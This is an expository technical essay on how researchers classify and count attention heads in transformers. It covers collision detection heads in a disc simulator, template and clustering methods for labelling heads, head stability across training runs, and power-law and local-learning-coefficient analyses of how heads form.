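This analysis isn't conclusive, and the researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses. The directions in which queries vary most may have little effect on the attention weights, so the head might treat queries from two different clusters the same way. The head's roles could also differ only in directions that the analysis leaves out. The researchers suggest a more direct test, which they haven't done yet. They would find weights for three new heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check that the three together reproduce the original head's output.

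Each role still needs its own description after the roles are separated. From its attention patterns, the head appeared to link the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The examples they had looked at did not reveal this limit. A mixed-role head can therefore also be a partial detector within one of its roles.

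To use a head with three unrelated roles, later layers must distinguish which role is active. Luger and colleagues point out that a head's output is a vector with many dimensions. The head can write the results of different behaviours in different directions, and later layers can read them separately. A single neuron cannot do this because its output always lies along one direction.

One head looks as if it has many roles but probably has one. Earlier work had identified it as an answer-selection head, which attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. On ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, but its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud with no separate clusters.

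Luger and colleagues then broke the attention down into features, which are directions in the model's vectors that represent recognisable content. In each example they traced, the head attended from a position where the model was about to produce some content to a position the model had marked as containing it, and copied that content. The features for "correct answer" and other kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. For the line-width head's years role, the features that line up this way are all about years.

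Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, but they aren't fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples, and they have no description of the role precise enough to test against every example. A loose description such as "attends to relevant content" would fit almost anything, so how many roles a head has depends partly on how general a description we accept.

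A third head was hard to label even though it scored very well on one test. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head was much less consistent on ordinary text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others it linked places from the same region with no odd one out. If we had only the made-up sentences, we would classify it as a true detector of items that don't belong.

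A score can also be too strict. Luger and colleagues rank heads by an induction score, which is the prefix-matching score measured on ordinary text. Some heads match earlier text more loosely than this score allows. In a poem, one of them attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the sounds match, and the features show that it then predicts a line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The induction score does not count this match, so a head can also get a low or middling score because the score defines induction more narrowly than the role the head plays.

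### Drawing the lines between types

Hitchcock and colleagues used gaps in the distribution of scores, such as the one between 0.8 and 0.95, to separate types of head. A threshold in a gap is less arbitrary than one in a smooth distribution. The boundaries are still approximate, and the paper gives no rule for classifying a head that scores 0.2 or 0.87. The plot also uses the same colour for all of its densest regions, so readers can see where the large clusters are but cannot compare their densities.

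The positions of the clusters also depend on the data. The head described above, which scores 0.95 for discs that have landed and 0 for falling ones, has an overall score of about 0.74 in simulations of 1,024 steps. In simulations of 2,048 steps, the discs would be in free fall only about 11% of the time, and the same head would score about 0.85, which is above the range that Hitchcock and colleagues give for partial heads. Longer simulations would narrow the gap between the clusters, and long enough ones would almost eliminate it. The radius and the choice of formula could also move the clusters.

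#### Matching against templates

An alternative is to write down the patterns a head might follow and count how often each one fits. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for the 16 heads of a small two-layer language model. They ablated each head by replacing its output with its average, and collected the 1,000 tokens, in 100,000 samples of text, whose prediction became most inaccurate. For each of these they noted the token that the head attended to most, and checked the case against four templates in a fixed order:

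1. In an induction pattern, a sequence from earlier in the text repeats.
2. In a bracket-matching pattern, which they call a Dyck pattern, the next token closes something. It may be a bracket or a quotation mark, or the "nor" that follows "neither".
3. A skip n-gram is a common sequence with a gap in it, such as "prevent ... from".
4. An n-gram is a common sequence with no gap.

Each case counts only towards the first template that fits, and the head takes its label from the template with the most cases, even if they aren't a majority. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head whose cases are 30% bracket matching, 10% skip n-grams, 20% n-grams and 40% unexplained, which they would label a bracket-matching head.

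Three heads received this label, which does not show how much they differ. Bracket matching accounted for 98%, 43.2% and 23.4% of their cases. The first is about as clear as a true collision detection head. The second also had 32.6% of its cases in skip n-grams, including abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A.", and looks more like a mixed-role head.

The templates left most of the third head's cases unexplained, so the researchers went through them by hand. Many involved brackets or something similar. The automatic rule for telling opening quotation marks from closing ones was sometimes too strict, and some cases involved text in capitals set off by runs of spaces. Most of the rest seemed to be skip n-grams. The templates were therefore largely at fault for the unexplained cases, although the researchers could learn this only by looking for patterns they already had in mind.

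The order of the templates matters because bracket matching is a special case of a skip n-gram. If those two templates were reversed and the list of skip n-grams were broad enough, all three heads could have received a different label. The researchers also wrote the lists of phrases themselves, and compiled the one for verbs such as "prevent ... from" by inspecting the cases they were trying to explain. The n-gram template is very permissive, since it accepts any sequence that occurs in at least two of the remaining cases, regardless of its length or how little the head attends to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some pattern missing from their list could account for the unexplained cases, so they added the manual inspection.

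Starting from the tokens whose predictions worsen most means that the label describes cases where the head matters to the model. But if a head has one strong role and one weak one, this method might show only the strong role, since tokens involving the weak one would rarely rank in the top 1,000.

The same approach could work for the discs, with templates such as "a touching disc", "the nearest disc" and "the highest disc". Their order would matter here too, because a touching disc is usually also the nearest one. If "the nearest disc" came first, it would account for most of the collisions.

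#### Learned groupings

Clustering algorithms can group heads without a list of templates, but researchers still have to choose what to measure and how many groups to accept. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clustered heads in ESM-C, a model trained on protein sequences, using features of their attention. One standard method for choosing the number of clusters favoured three, and another favoured two. The researchers chose three because this put heads that attend at a fixed distance and heads that attend to particular amino acids in separate clusters, which made the clusters easier to interpret. That reason is sensible, but it means the number of types partly reflects what the researchers could recognise.

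Luger et al. and Wang et al. both relied on people to read examples, which is slow for a model with thousands of heads. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu et al. (2026) instead treat each attention pattern as an image and have a vision model learn what these images look like. They used StarCoder2, a family of language models for computer code, the largest of which has 1,920 heads. Every input is 256 tokens long, so every pattern is a 256 × 256 grid of weights.

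Katzy and colleagues' vision model is a masked autoencoder. It is given half of each attention pattern and learns to fill in the hidden half, which it can do only by picking up regularities such as diagonals and vertical lines. After training on 72 million patterns, it can summarise any new pattern as a list of 512 numbers. For each head, they then collected about 110,000 patterns from 11 tasks, such as predicting a closing bracket or the end of a line, and grouped those with similar summaries.

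The groups include diagonals like those of induction heads, vertical lines where many positions attend to one token, and square blocks that the researchers hadn't seen described before. The square blocks didn't appear in the task that used random tokens, which suggests that they reflect something in real code. Some heads produced many different groups of patterns, especially in the later layers of the middle-sized model. One example pattern combines strong attention near the diagonal with vertical lines, a hint that a single head may have more than one behaviour.

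But a head's picture can change while its role stays the same, so a group of pictures doesn't necessarily correspond to a role. The line-width head, for example, attends from newline to newline, so its picture would change with the length of the lines. The vision model grouped diagonals of different positions and intensities together, but it separated two similar patterns of square blocks because it processes each picture as a whole and the blocks differed in size. Katzy and colleagues also clustered each head's patterns separately, because clustering all the patterns together required too much computation. Each group therefore contains one head's patterns on different inputs, and the groups don't directly identify types that several heads share.

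Katzy and colleagues wrote no templates, but they made other choices that affect which patterns the method can find. They used only Java code and trained the vision model only on patterns from correct predictions. They also took the logarithm of every weight; without this step, the model failed to reconstruct the hidden parts of the patterns. The logarithm makes faint structure visible, but it reduces the difference between a weight of 0.9 and one of 0.01, which strongly affects the head's output. They present the method as a way to find heads worth studying, and say that it doesn't explain what the patterns do.

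Applying this method to the disc simulator would also require choosing an order for the discs. In code, neighbouring rows and columns of the picture belong to neighbouring tokens, so a regular behaviour often leaves a line or a block. The discs have no natural order, and renumbering them would scramble the picture without changing any weight. Even a head that detected collisions perfectly would appear as scattered dots. Sorting the discs from left to right would bring many touching pairs close to the diagonal, but discs resting on one another in different columns of the pile would still be hard to tell from near neighbours. Sorting them by height would give a different picture of the same head.

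## Counting the heads across layers and training runs

Head 2-6 of the disc simulator is a collision detection head in two training runs, but in another it scores 0.02 and is unrelated to collisions. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so these results don't conflict. To learn whether training regularly produces collision detection heads, researchers have to count the heads of each type in each run, or match heads by what they attend to.

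### Head numbers and layer numbers

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the argument in equations. Let π be any reordering of the heads in a layer, and give head i the matrices that head π(i) had before:

W′_Q,i = W_Q,π(i), and likewise for W_K, W_V and W_O

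The layer's output is then the same as before for every input. Training doesn't favour any position either, because the heads in a layer normally start from random weights with the same distribution and the same rule updates them all. So a role that head 6 has in one run is just as likely to appear in head 1 in the next.

Layer numbers carry information because each layer reads what earlier layers have written, so swapping two layers would usually change the output. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways parts of two models could correspond. They could have the same function, form at the same stage of training, sit at similar depths, connect to other parts in the same way, or have weights in the same region of the space of possible weights. Counting collision detection heads by layer tests whether heads that meet the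 same definition also sit at similar depths.

The same head number can recur across training runs by chance. Head 2-1 is a collision detection head in at least four of the five simulator runs. If each run's collision detection heads in that layer had random numbers, the probability that some number would belong to a collision detection head in four or more runs would be slightly above 50%.

Comparing the weights is no more reliable. If we double every query and halve every key, the dot products and the attention pattern stay the same. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity* gives the general rule that a matching change to W_K can cancel the effect of multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix. Two heads can therefore have very different weights and behave identically. Attention patterns don't have this problem because position 3 of a sentence, or disc 3 of a given state, is the same thing in every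 run.

### Counts in the disc simulator

All five training runs produced a mixture of true and partial collision detection heads. Hitchcock and colleagues found them in every layer except the first, and a bar chart in their paper shows the number of each type by layer and run.

The paper also lists the individual heads whose attention-distance correlation follows a power law during training, which happens only in collision detection heads. The totals below don't appear in the paper but come from counting the distinct heads in that list. They include both true and partial heads and leave out six collision detection heads that have no ordinary power law.

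| Training run | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All runs | 0 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 44 |

Adding the six exceptions gives 50 collision detection heads out of 160, or about 42% of the 120 heads outside the first layer. Every run has at least seven, so the attention patterns suggest that the network never relies on a single head for this behaviour.

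The totals rise with depth, but the six missing heads could remove most of the rise. Four of them are in one layer of one run, most likely layer 2 of run 4, the only layer after the first with no heads in the table. If so, layer 2 has at least 14 collision detection heads in total, not far below the 16 listed for layer 3. Among the individual runs, only run 0 shows a steady rise.

The empty first layer is a much clearer result, and Hitchcock and colleagues don't explain it. Induction heads can't form in the first layer because the vectors there contain nothing about preceding tokens. Collision detection heads have no such obstacle, because a disc's vector contains its position from the start, and a dot product can express squared distance:

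−d_ij² = 2 p_i · p_j − |p_i|² − |p_j|²

If a query contains 2p_i, −|p_i|² and −1, and a key contains p_j, 1 and |p_j|², their dot product is −|p_i − p_j|². A first-layer head could detect nearby discs by adding a constant to this dot product and scaling up the result.

The difficulty may be precision. The query and key matrices can't square a number, so the embedding would have to supply the squares, and the embedding's two layers can only approximate them with straight-line pieces. Measured from the middle of the box, |p|² goes up to 245, so an error of half a percent in the largest squares would exceed 1, the squared distance at which discs touch. Later layers have had more processing steps to prepare a suitable vector. This is only a guess, but one could test it by giving the simulator a deeper embedding and checking whether collision detection heads then appear in the first layer.

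The number of heads also doesn't measure how much collision detection a layer does. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head can be split into two without changing the layer's output. One new head might write 30% of the original output and the other 70%. Both keep the original attention pattern, so the count goes from one to two. Run 1, with four heads in layer 2, may therefore do no more collision detection there than run 0 does with two.

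The same type of head can develop in every training run of a language model, but in different layers. Trott looked for previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released nine extra training runs of each size. He scored each head by its average attention to the previous token in ten short stories. Heads with high scores appeared at about the same stage of training in every run, but not always in the same layer. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

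When Trott instead scored heads by dividing attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, the timing results stayed much the same, but the results about layers changed. The choice of score may therefore change a table of heads by layer without affecting the claim that every run develops the heads.

### Matching heads between runs

Counting depends on having a definition of the type. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, avoided this by comparing attention patterns directly. They chose one training run as the anchor and gave each of its heads a stability score as follows:

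1. They ran the anchor and a second run on the same prompt, and turned each head's attention pattern into one long list of weights. For a head from each run, they computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the patterns are the same and 0 if the heads never attend to the same place.
2. They averaged this similarity over 100 prompts.
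3. They compared the anchor head with every head in the same layer of the second run, and kept the highest average.
4. They repeated this for all the other runs and averaged the results.

In symbols, the stability of anchor head h over N training runs is

S_h = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_n max_k mean_p cos(A_h(p), A_k(p))

where n is another run, k is a head in the same layer of that run, p is a prompt and A is an attention pattern.

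Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models across 26 architectures. Twenty-four of the architectures cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, two training rules, and the presence or absence of the layers that process each vector separately. They trained each of these 50 times. The other two architectures are versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, which they trained five times each.

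In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in any layer of the other run, most heads still matched best in the same layer, though many in the middle layers matched best in a neighbouring one. This supports comparing counts by layer, but a difference of one layer between two runs should be given little weight.

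#### What a high similarity means

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated heads would be. For example, one head might always attend to the previous token and another to the first token. In these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so both heads must attend from the first token to itself, and both attend from the second token to the first. On a prompt of 5 tokens they agree at two of the five positions, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.4. On a prompt of 50 tokens the similarity is 0.04.

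Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer prompts. Part of the fall could come from this arithmetic, which would affect any two heads that differ.

Resting positions can also raise the similarity. Suppose that at some position in the text, two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the first token and the other 0.1 on different tokens. Their similarity at that position is about 0.99, even though they have only their resting position in common.

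Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same layer of the same model. Heads in the early and late layers were the most alike, and heads in the middle layers were the most distinct. Stability follows almost the same pattern. If all the heads in layer 1 are alike, each will have an excellent match in another run whether or not any particular role recurs. Subtracting the average similarity between heads in the layer from each head's best-match similarity would help, because it would leave only the similarity specific to that head.

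The best-match rule can also hide differences in the number of heads. Suppose the anchor run has three collision detection heads in a layer and another run has only one. All three can match that one head, so all three look stable. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) instead pairs heads one to one, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost. Under that rule, two of the three heads would have to pair with something else, which would reveal the mismatch. But one-to-one pairing would also penalise a run for splitting one head into two, which may not affect the output.

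Nobody seems to have applied either method to the disc simulator, where both would be useful for comparing partial heads across runs. Partial heads from different runs can all score between 0.3 and 0.8 and still work under different conditions. One run's might detect collisions only between settled discs, and another's only near the left wall. To check, one could give all five networks the same states and compare the heads' attention patterns separately for falling and settled discs. Two heads that work only on settled discs would have matching patterns for those discs, unlike a head that works under a different condition.

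#### Weight decay and importance

Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability is negative in all 18 architectures with more than two layers, though it ranges from −0.03 to −0.96. (In a 2-layer model, the correlation is computed from only two points, so it is always 1 or −1 and is uninformative.) This suggested that stability might improve if training kept the weights small.

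They tested this by comparing Adam, a standard training rule, with AdamW, which adds weight decay, shrinking every weight slightly at each step. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, while prediction quality barely changed. The gains were small in the 2-layer and 4-layer models that also had the usual non-attention layers.

So two networks can predict equally well and still differ in how reproducible their heads are. But AdamW may raise the score partly by making attention patterns flatter. Smaller queries and keys give smaller dot products, which spread attention more evenly, and two evenly spread patterns have a high cosine similarity whatever the heads do.

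Hitchcock and colleagues trained their simulators with Adam and no weight decay. Weight decay made little difference in the most similar of Bali and colleagues' language models. The comparison is loose, because the simulators model discs rather than text, but it gives no particular reason to expect weight decay would have changed the counts much.

Bali and colleagues also removed each head's output in the anchor model and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the head's stability. The correlation tended to become more negative in deeper layers, so removing the less stable heads there did more damage than removing the stable ones.

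They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, two unrelated quantities would often have a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat recurrence as a sign of importance. If it holds, keeping only the heads that appear in every run would tend to discard the ones that deeper layers depend on most.

### What recurrence supports

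The collision detection heads appeared in all five training runs, so they are unlikely to be a fluke of one set of starting weights. But five runs give only a rough estimate of how often training produces them. If only 55% of runs produced such heads, all five would still have them about 5% of the time. If 50 out of 50 runs had them, the same calculation would put the rate at 94% or more.

The 50 collision detection heads count as fewer than 50 independent confirmations, because heads in the same run read the same vectors and train together to reduce the same error. If one head retrieves the position of a touching disc, a second head that retrieves it reduces the error less. Four of the six exceptions are in one layer of one run, which is evidence of this dependence. If the exceptions had fallen at random among the 50 heads, the chance of four landing in the same layer of the same run would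 be well below 1%.

It is safer to treat each run as one observation. If the layer with the fewest collision detection heads were equally likely to be any of the four, it would be the first layer in all five runs only about once in 1,000 times. So even with this few runs, the empty first layer is probably due to something about the network or the task rather than chance.

The heads could recur across training runs even if the model doesn't use them. All five runs have the same architecture and learn from the same kind of data, so a by-product of training could recur as reliably as a useful mechanism. Language-model heads that attend to a default token are a familiar example of such a by-product. Trott therefore treats an attention pattern as necessary but not sufficient for calling a head a previous-token head.

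When two labels fit the same heads, finding those heads in many training runs also doesn't show which label is right. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb", for example, such a head should attend from "lamb" to "marinated", which indicates that the lamb is food. Across nine training runs of the smallest Pythia model, the head that did this most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

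Trott found previous-token heads in those same layers, in the same nine runs. The informative word in these sentences always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so a previous-token head would look like a disambiguation head. When Rivière and Trott separated the two words, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", the behaviour in the smallest model depended heavily on the position of the informative word. Many of the heads may therefore be previous-token heads. If so, both labels recur in every run, and more runs wouldn't help to choose between them. The altered sentences do help, because a previous-token head and a disambiguation head would attend to different words in them.

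For the same reason, training the simulator another 50 times would not settle whether its heads detect nearness or contact.

Researchers sometimes cite recurring heads as support for the universality hypothesis, which holds that models trained on similar tasks learn similar internal mechanisms. The simulator results support a narrow version of this hypothesis. Hitchcock and colleagues changed the starting weights but kept the same architecture, training settings and kind of physical system, and they acknowledge that they studied a single model. Their counts are weak evidence about a simulator with twelve layers, or one for objects of different shapes, such as *RigidFormer*.

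Models could also be alike in ways that a comparison of heads misses. Bali and colleagues compared the vectors that each layer passes on after its heads have added their outputs, and found them much more similar between runs than the heads were. They used a different measure for the vectors, centred kernel alignment, which checks whether two models treat the same inputs as similar to one another. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, because 0.9 on one measure needn't mean the same as 0.9 on the other. But different sets of heads can add up to similar vectors, so two runs of the disc simulator could compute the same collision forces with different numbers of true and partial heads.

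## How collision heads form during training

The scores and counts so far describe heads at the end of training. Hitchcock and colleagues also measured heads at earlier checkpoints to see how collision detection heads form. They report that a head usually starts to detect collisions at about the same time as its attention-distance correlation c starts to follow a power law and its local learning coefficient (LLC) levels off. The LLC estimates how degenerate the loss surface is near the current weights. If these changes in c and the LLC happened only in collision detection heads, they could help confirm labels based on attention patterns alone.

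### From partial to true detector

The paper follows one head in detail. The fitted curves in the paper identify it as head 2-1 of run 0, in the third layer. The head first detects collisions only below a certain height, near the floor of the box, and later detects them almost everywhere.

This order makes sense given the training data. Most contacts happen in the pile on the floor, so detecting those probably reduces the error most. The head may also have had an easy cue, because the vectors of discs near the floor contain information about the floor from the start. To test this, one could take a checkpoint from the partial stage and delete the floor particles from the input, leaving the discs where they are. If the head then stopped detecting collisions near the floor, it must have been using this information.

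Hitchcock and colleagues fitted one curve to c for each stage, with t as the training step:

|c| = 4.44 t^−0.32, from step 4,352 to step 12,032

|c| = 0.46 t^−0.08, from step 14,976 to step 64,000

On the first curve, |c| falls from about 0.30 to 0.22, and on the second from about 0.21 to 0.19, even though the head becomes a better detector. A head that attends only to the closest discs can have a smaller |c| than one whose attention falls off gradually. But |c| would also fall if the head were gradually losing its preference for nearby discs. The evidence that it improved comes from drawings of its attention.

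The LLC levels off briefly during the partial stage, then rises and levels off again at a higher value. It changes much less sharply than c. Among the heads whose LLC the paper plots, those with a single power law have no intermediate plateau.

Hitchcock and colleagues report this transition in only one of the 50 collision detection heads. Still, anyone examining the network at step 12,000 would have called head 2-1 a partial detector, so a label describes a head at a particular checkpoint. Some heads that were still partial at step 64,000 might have become true detectors with more training.

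### What a power law is

A quantity follows a power law in t if it is proportional to t^−α for some fixed exponent α. Every doubling of t then multiplies it by the same factor, 2^−α. With α = 0.32, each doubling of the training time reduces |c| by about 20%, and with α = 0.08 by about 5%. An exponentially decaying quantity instead falls by the same fraction in every equal stretch of time. Taking logarithms of the power law |c| = A t^−α gives

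log |c| = log A − α log t

so it appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. Hitchcock and colleagues looked for straight sections in such plots and fitted lines to them.

The paper discusses power laws because of what they suggest about the loss surface. Training moves the weights downhill on this surface, and the shape of the valley affects how quickly they reach the bottom. The paper illustrates this with a textbook example in which a single weight x moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope. In the equations below, x′ is the rate at which x changes, and x starts at 1.

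- If the loss is x²/2, then x′ = −x, and x = e^−t.
- If the loss is x⁴/4, then x′ = −x³, and x = 1/√(1 + 2t).

With the first loss, x reaches 0.1 after 2.3 time units and 0.01 after 4.6. With the second, it takes 49.5 time units to reach 0.1 and about 5,000 to reach 0.01, because the second loss is much flatter near its minimum. At x = 0.1, the slope is 0.1 for the first loss but only 0.001 for the second. For large t, x under the second loss is almost proportional to t^−1/2, which is a power law. The minimum of the second loss is degenerate because the second derivative there is zero.

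For losses with many weights, the paper uses a number called the Łojasiewicz exponent, θ, which is at least 1/2 and less than 1. It describes how quickly the slope vanishes near a minimum. If θ is 1/2, the weights converge exponentially. If θ is larger, the theory guarantees only a power law, with exponent

α = (1 − θ) / (2θ − 1)

For x⁴/4, θ is 3/4, which gives α = 1/2 as above. The guarantee extends to any sufficiently smooth measurement of the weights, so it could apply to c.

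Hitchcock and colleagues therefore suggest that a degenerate region of the loss surface, which they call an "effective potential", governs how each collision detection head forms. On this hypothesis, head 2-1 changed from a partial to a true detector by moving to a region with a different degree of degeneracy.

The theory describes smooth motion at a speed equal to the slope, but the simulators learned from random batches using Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of the gradient's recent size, so a gentler slope doesn't necessarily mean smaller steps. If random variation between batches dominates that average, the steps do shrink with the slope, roughly as the theory assumes. The paper doesn't check whether this happens.

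Another problem is that the theory concerns |c − c*|, the distance between a measurement c and the final value c* that it approaches, while the fits use |c|. The two are the same only if c approaches zero, but a head that detects collisions should keep some correlation with distance. The paper's fits also suggest that c often settles at a nonzero value. In 17 of the 44 heads with a power law, the fitted section ends before training does, and the paper describes the end of that section as the point where the correlation stops changing.

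This matters for the exponents. For example, the curve

|c| = 0.168 + 5.54 t^−1/2

agrees with the second curve for head 2-1 to within 1% over the whole fitted section. It approaches 0.168 with an exponent of 1/2, whereas the original approaches zero with an exponent of 0.08. Two curves that are almost identical over the observed steps therefore imply very different degrees of degeneracy. The paper gives the exponent as 0.082 ± 0.002, but this margin assumes that |c| follows a pure power law and that the errors at different checkpoints are independent.

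### Do the power laws confirm the labels?

Hitchcock and colleagues found power laws in 44 of the 50 collision detection heads and in none of the other 110 heads. Of the six collision detection heads that are exceptions, three have no obvious power law. In the other three, |c| grows over training, giving a "power law" with a positive exponent. Taken at face value, how a head develops closely matches what it ends up doing.

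However, both c and the collision detection score come from the same attention weights. If a head's attention doesn't depend on distance, its score is low and its c stays near zero. Its |c| then mostly reflects noise, which is unlikely to form a straight line on a logarithmic plot. So many heads could fail the power-law test for the same reason they have low scores.

A more informative comparison would use heads that respond to distance without detecting collisions, such as a head that attends to discs on the far side of the box. If the correlation in these heads didn't follow a power law, that would suggest the power law is more specific to collision detection. The paper doesn't report how many of the 110 heads had a correlation large enough to track.

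The fits also vary in quality. Across the 45 fitted sections (two of them in head 2-1), R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, ranges from 0.525 to 0.982, so the worst fit leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. Hitchcock and colleagues chose the straight sections by inspecting the plots, and they give no rule for where a section starts or ends. They also don't say whether they knew each head's score when they chose.

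A high R² doesn't establish a power law either, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough section. None of the 45 sections covers a fivefold increase in t, and 16 cover less than a doubling. The shortest, from head 1-4 of run 0, spans steps 4,864 to 5,734. Its R² is 0.934, and |c| falls by about 12% over it. An exponential curve with the same start and end would differ from the fitted power law by at most 0.3%, but the R² implies that the measurements scatter around the line by about 1%, so this section is too short to tell the two curves apart.

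All 11 power laws with exponents above 0.5 come from sections that cover less than a doubling. The evidence is better for the 27 heads whose sections continue to the end of training, and R² is above 0.9 for 22 of them. These heads seem to change slowly and steadily, but a curve that levels off above zero might fit equally well.

A stronger test would use sections chosen by a fixed rule, without reference to the scores. It would fit an exponential, a pure power law and a power law with a non-zero limit to the first part of each section, and compare their predictions for later checkpoints.

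Hitchcock and colleagues argue that if structures in a network converge as power laws, the ones that form early will be much better developed than those that form late. For example, if an error is proportional to 1/t, where t is training time, halving it means training for twice as long. They also suggest that power-law convergence would make fine-tuning, a short period of further training on new data, unlikely to change these structures much, although they note that fine-tuning has a different loss surface.

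### The local learning coefficient

The LLC depends on the loss rather than on where a head attends, so it could provide more independent evidence. To define it for one head, we hold all other weights fixed and consider the volume of settings of the head's own weights, near their current values, that keep the loss within a small tolerance. If λ is the LLC, halving a very small tolerance divides this volume by about 2^λ. Wang and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that halve the remaining gap to the best loss.

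With one weight x and a loss of x², a tolerance of ε allows x to be anywhere between −√ε and √ε. Halving ε divides the length of this interval by √2, so the LLC, λ, is 1/2. With a loss of x⁴, the valley is flatter and more degenerate, and the length is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is lower, at 1/4.

A lower LLC doesn't always accompany slower convergence, though it does in these two examples. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x². The loss doesn't depend on y, so λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for a loss of x² + y². Yet x converges exponentially in both cases. Hitchcock and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the two kinds of degeneracy is complex and not fully understood. A plateau in the LLC therefore isn't evidence enough to conclude that a head is following a power law.

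Measuring the volume directly would be impractical, since each head in the simulator has about 8,000 weights. Instead, Hitchcock and colleagues estimate the LLC of a head at a checkpoint as follows:

1. They let the head's weights wander for 10,000 small steps. Each step combines random noise with a pull towards lower loss and a pull back towards the starting weights.
2. They discard the first 9,000 steps and average the loss over the rest.
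3. They subtract the loss at the starting weights and multiply the difference by a constant, 1385.

If moving a head's weights away from their trained values raises the loss a lot, the head needs precise weights and its local learning coefficient (LLC) is high. They repeated the procedure eight times at each checkpoint for head 2-1, and four times for the other heads they plotted.

The researchers could not find one group of settings for estimating the LLC that worked for every collision detection head at every checkpoint. The procedure settled slowly at early checkpoints. Larger steps would have helped there, but they made the procedure unstable at later checkpoints. Larger batches and longer runs only partly solved the problem, so the researchers plot the LLC for only 21 of the 50 collision detection heads.

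The plots leave out the six exceptions and the 110 heads that don't detect collisions, so we can't tell whether a plateau is specific to collision detection heads. The LLC of a head that learned to attend to the fastest disc might also level off once the head's weights settled. The plots also include only two of the 17 heads whose power law ends before training does, so they mostly cover heads that were still changing slowly at step 64,000.

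The method also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which Wang and colleagues consider unlikely during training. They can't guarantee that individual estimates are accurate, but they are more confident about which of two estimates is higher. In head 2-1, the estimated LLC is higher in the true stage than in the partial one. If that order is right, the true detector needs more precise weights, perhaps because it has to work at every height in the box.

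Wang and colleagues' results show how the LLC can support a classification of heads. They estimated it throughout training for all 16 heads of their two-layer language model and clustered the curves by shape. The clusters matched the functional types they had assigned by other means. In the second layer, induction and bracket-matching heads tended to have lower LLCs than heads that memorise many common sequences. This result is informative because it compares types of head, which the simulator's LLC plots do not do.

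Wang and colleagues also estimated the LLC on computer code alone. Two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary training data, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. When they ablated each head, that one mattered more for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters. The code estimates also suggested that the two heads formed several thousand steps apart, and ablations during training supported this.

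A similar test in the simulator would estimate each head's LLC separately for states with many collisions and states with few. If a head mainly detects collisions, the loss should depend more on its weights in states with many collisions.

### Susceptibility to collision force

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues came close to running this test in a follow-up paper, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026). They trained a very similar simulator, with the same numbers of discs, layers and heads, and measured how it responds to a small change in its data distribution. They call this response a susceptibility, by analogy with magnetic susceptibility, which measures how a material's magnetisation responds to an external field.

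In this case the change gives slightly more weight to states with a large total collision force. For a state s, the total force ψ(s) is the sum of the spring forces between all pairs of overlapping discs. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample many settings of the weights, w, near a checkpoint, in much the same way as for the LLC.
2. For each setting, compute the average loss L(w) and the covariance, across states, between the collision force and the loss on each state, ℓ(s, w). This covariance is large if the errors are concentrated in states with strong collisions.
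3. Take the covariance of these two quantities across the sampled settings, and reverse its sign.

As a formula, and leaving out a small correction, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov_w( L(w), Cov_s( ψ(s), ℓ(s, w) ) )

In a made-up example, one setting of the weights has an average loss of 1.0 and a covariance between loss and collision force of 0.2. In a second setting, these rise to 1.4 and 0.8. The second setting is worse overall and its errors are more concentrated in collisions, so χ is negative, at −0.06. If the covariance had fallen instead, χ would be positive.

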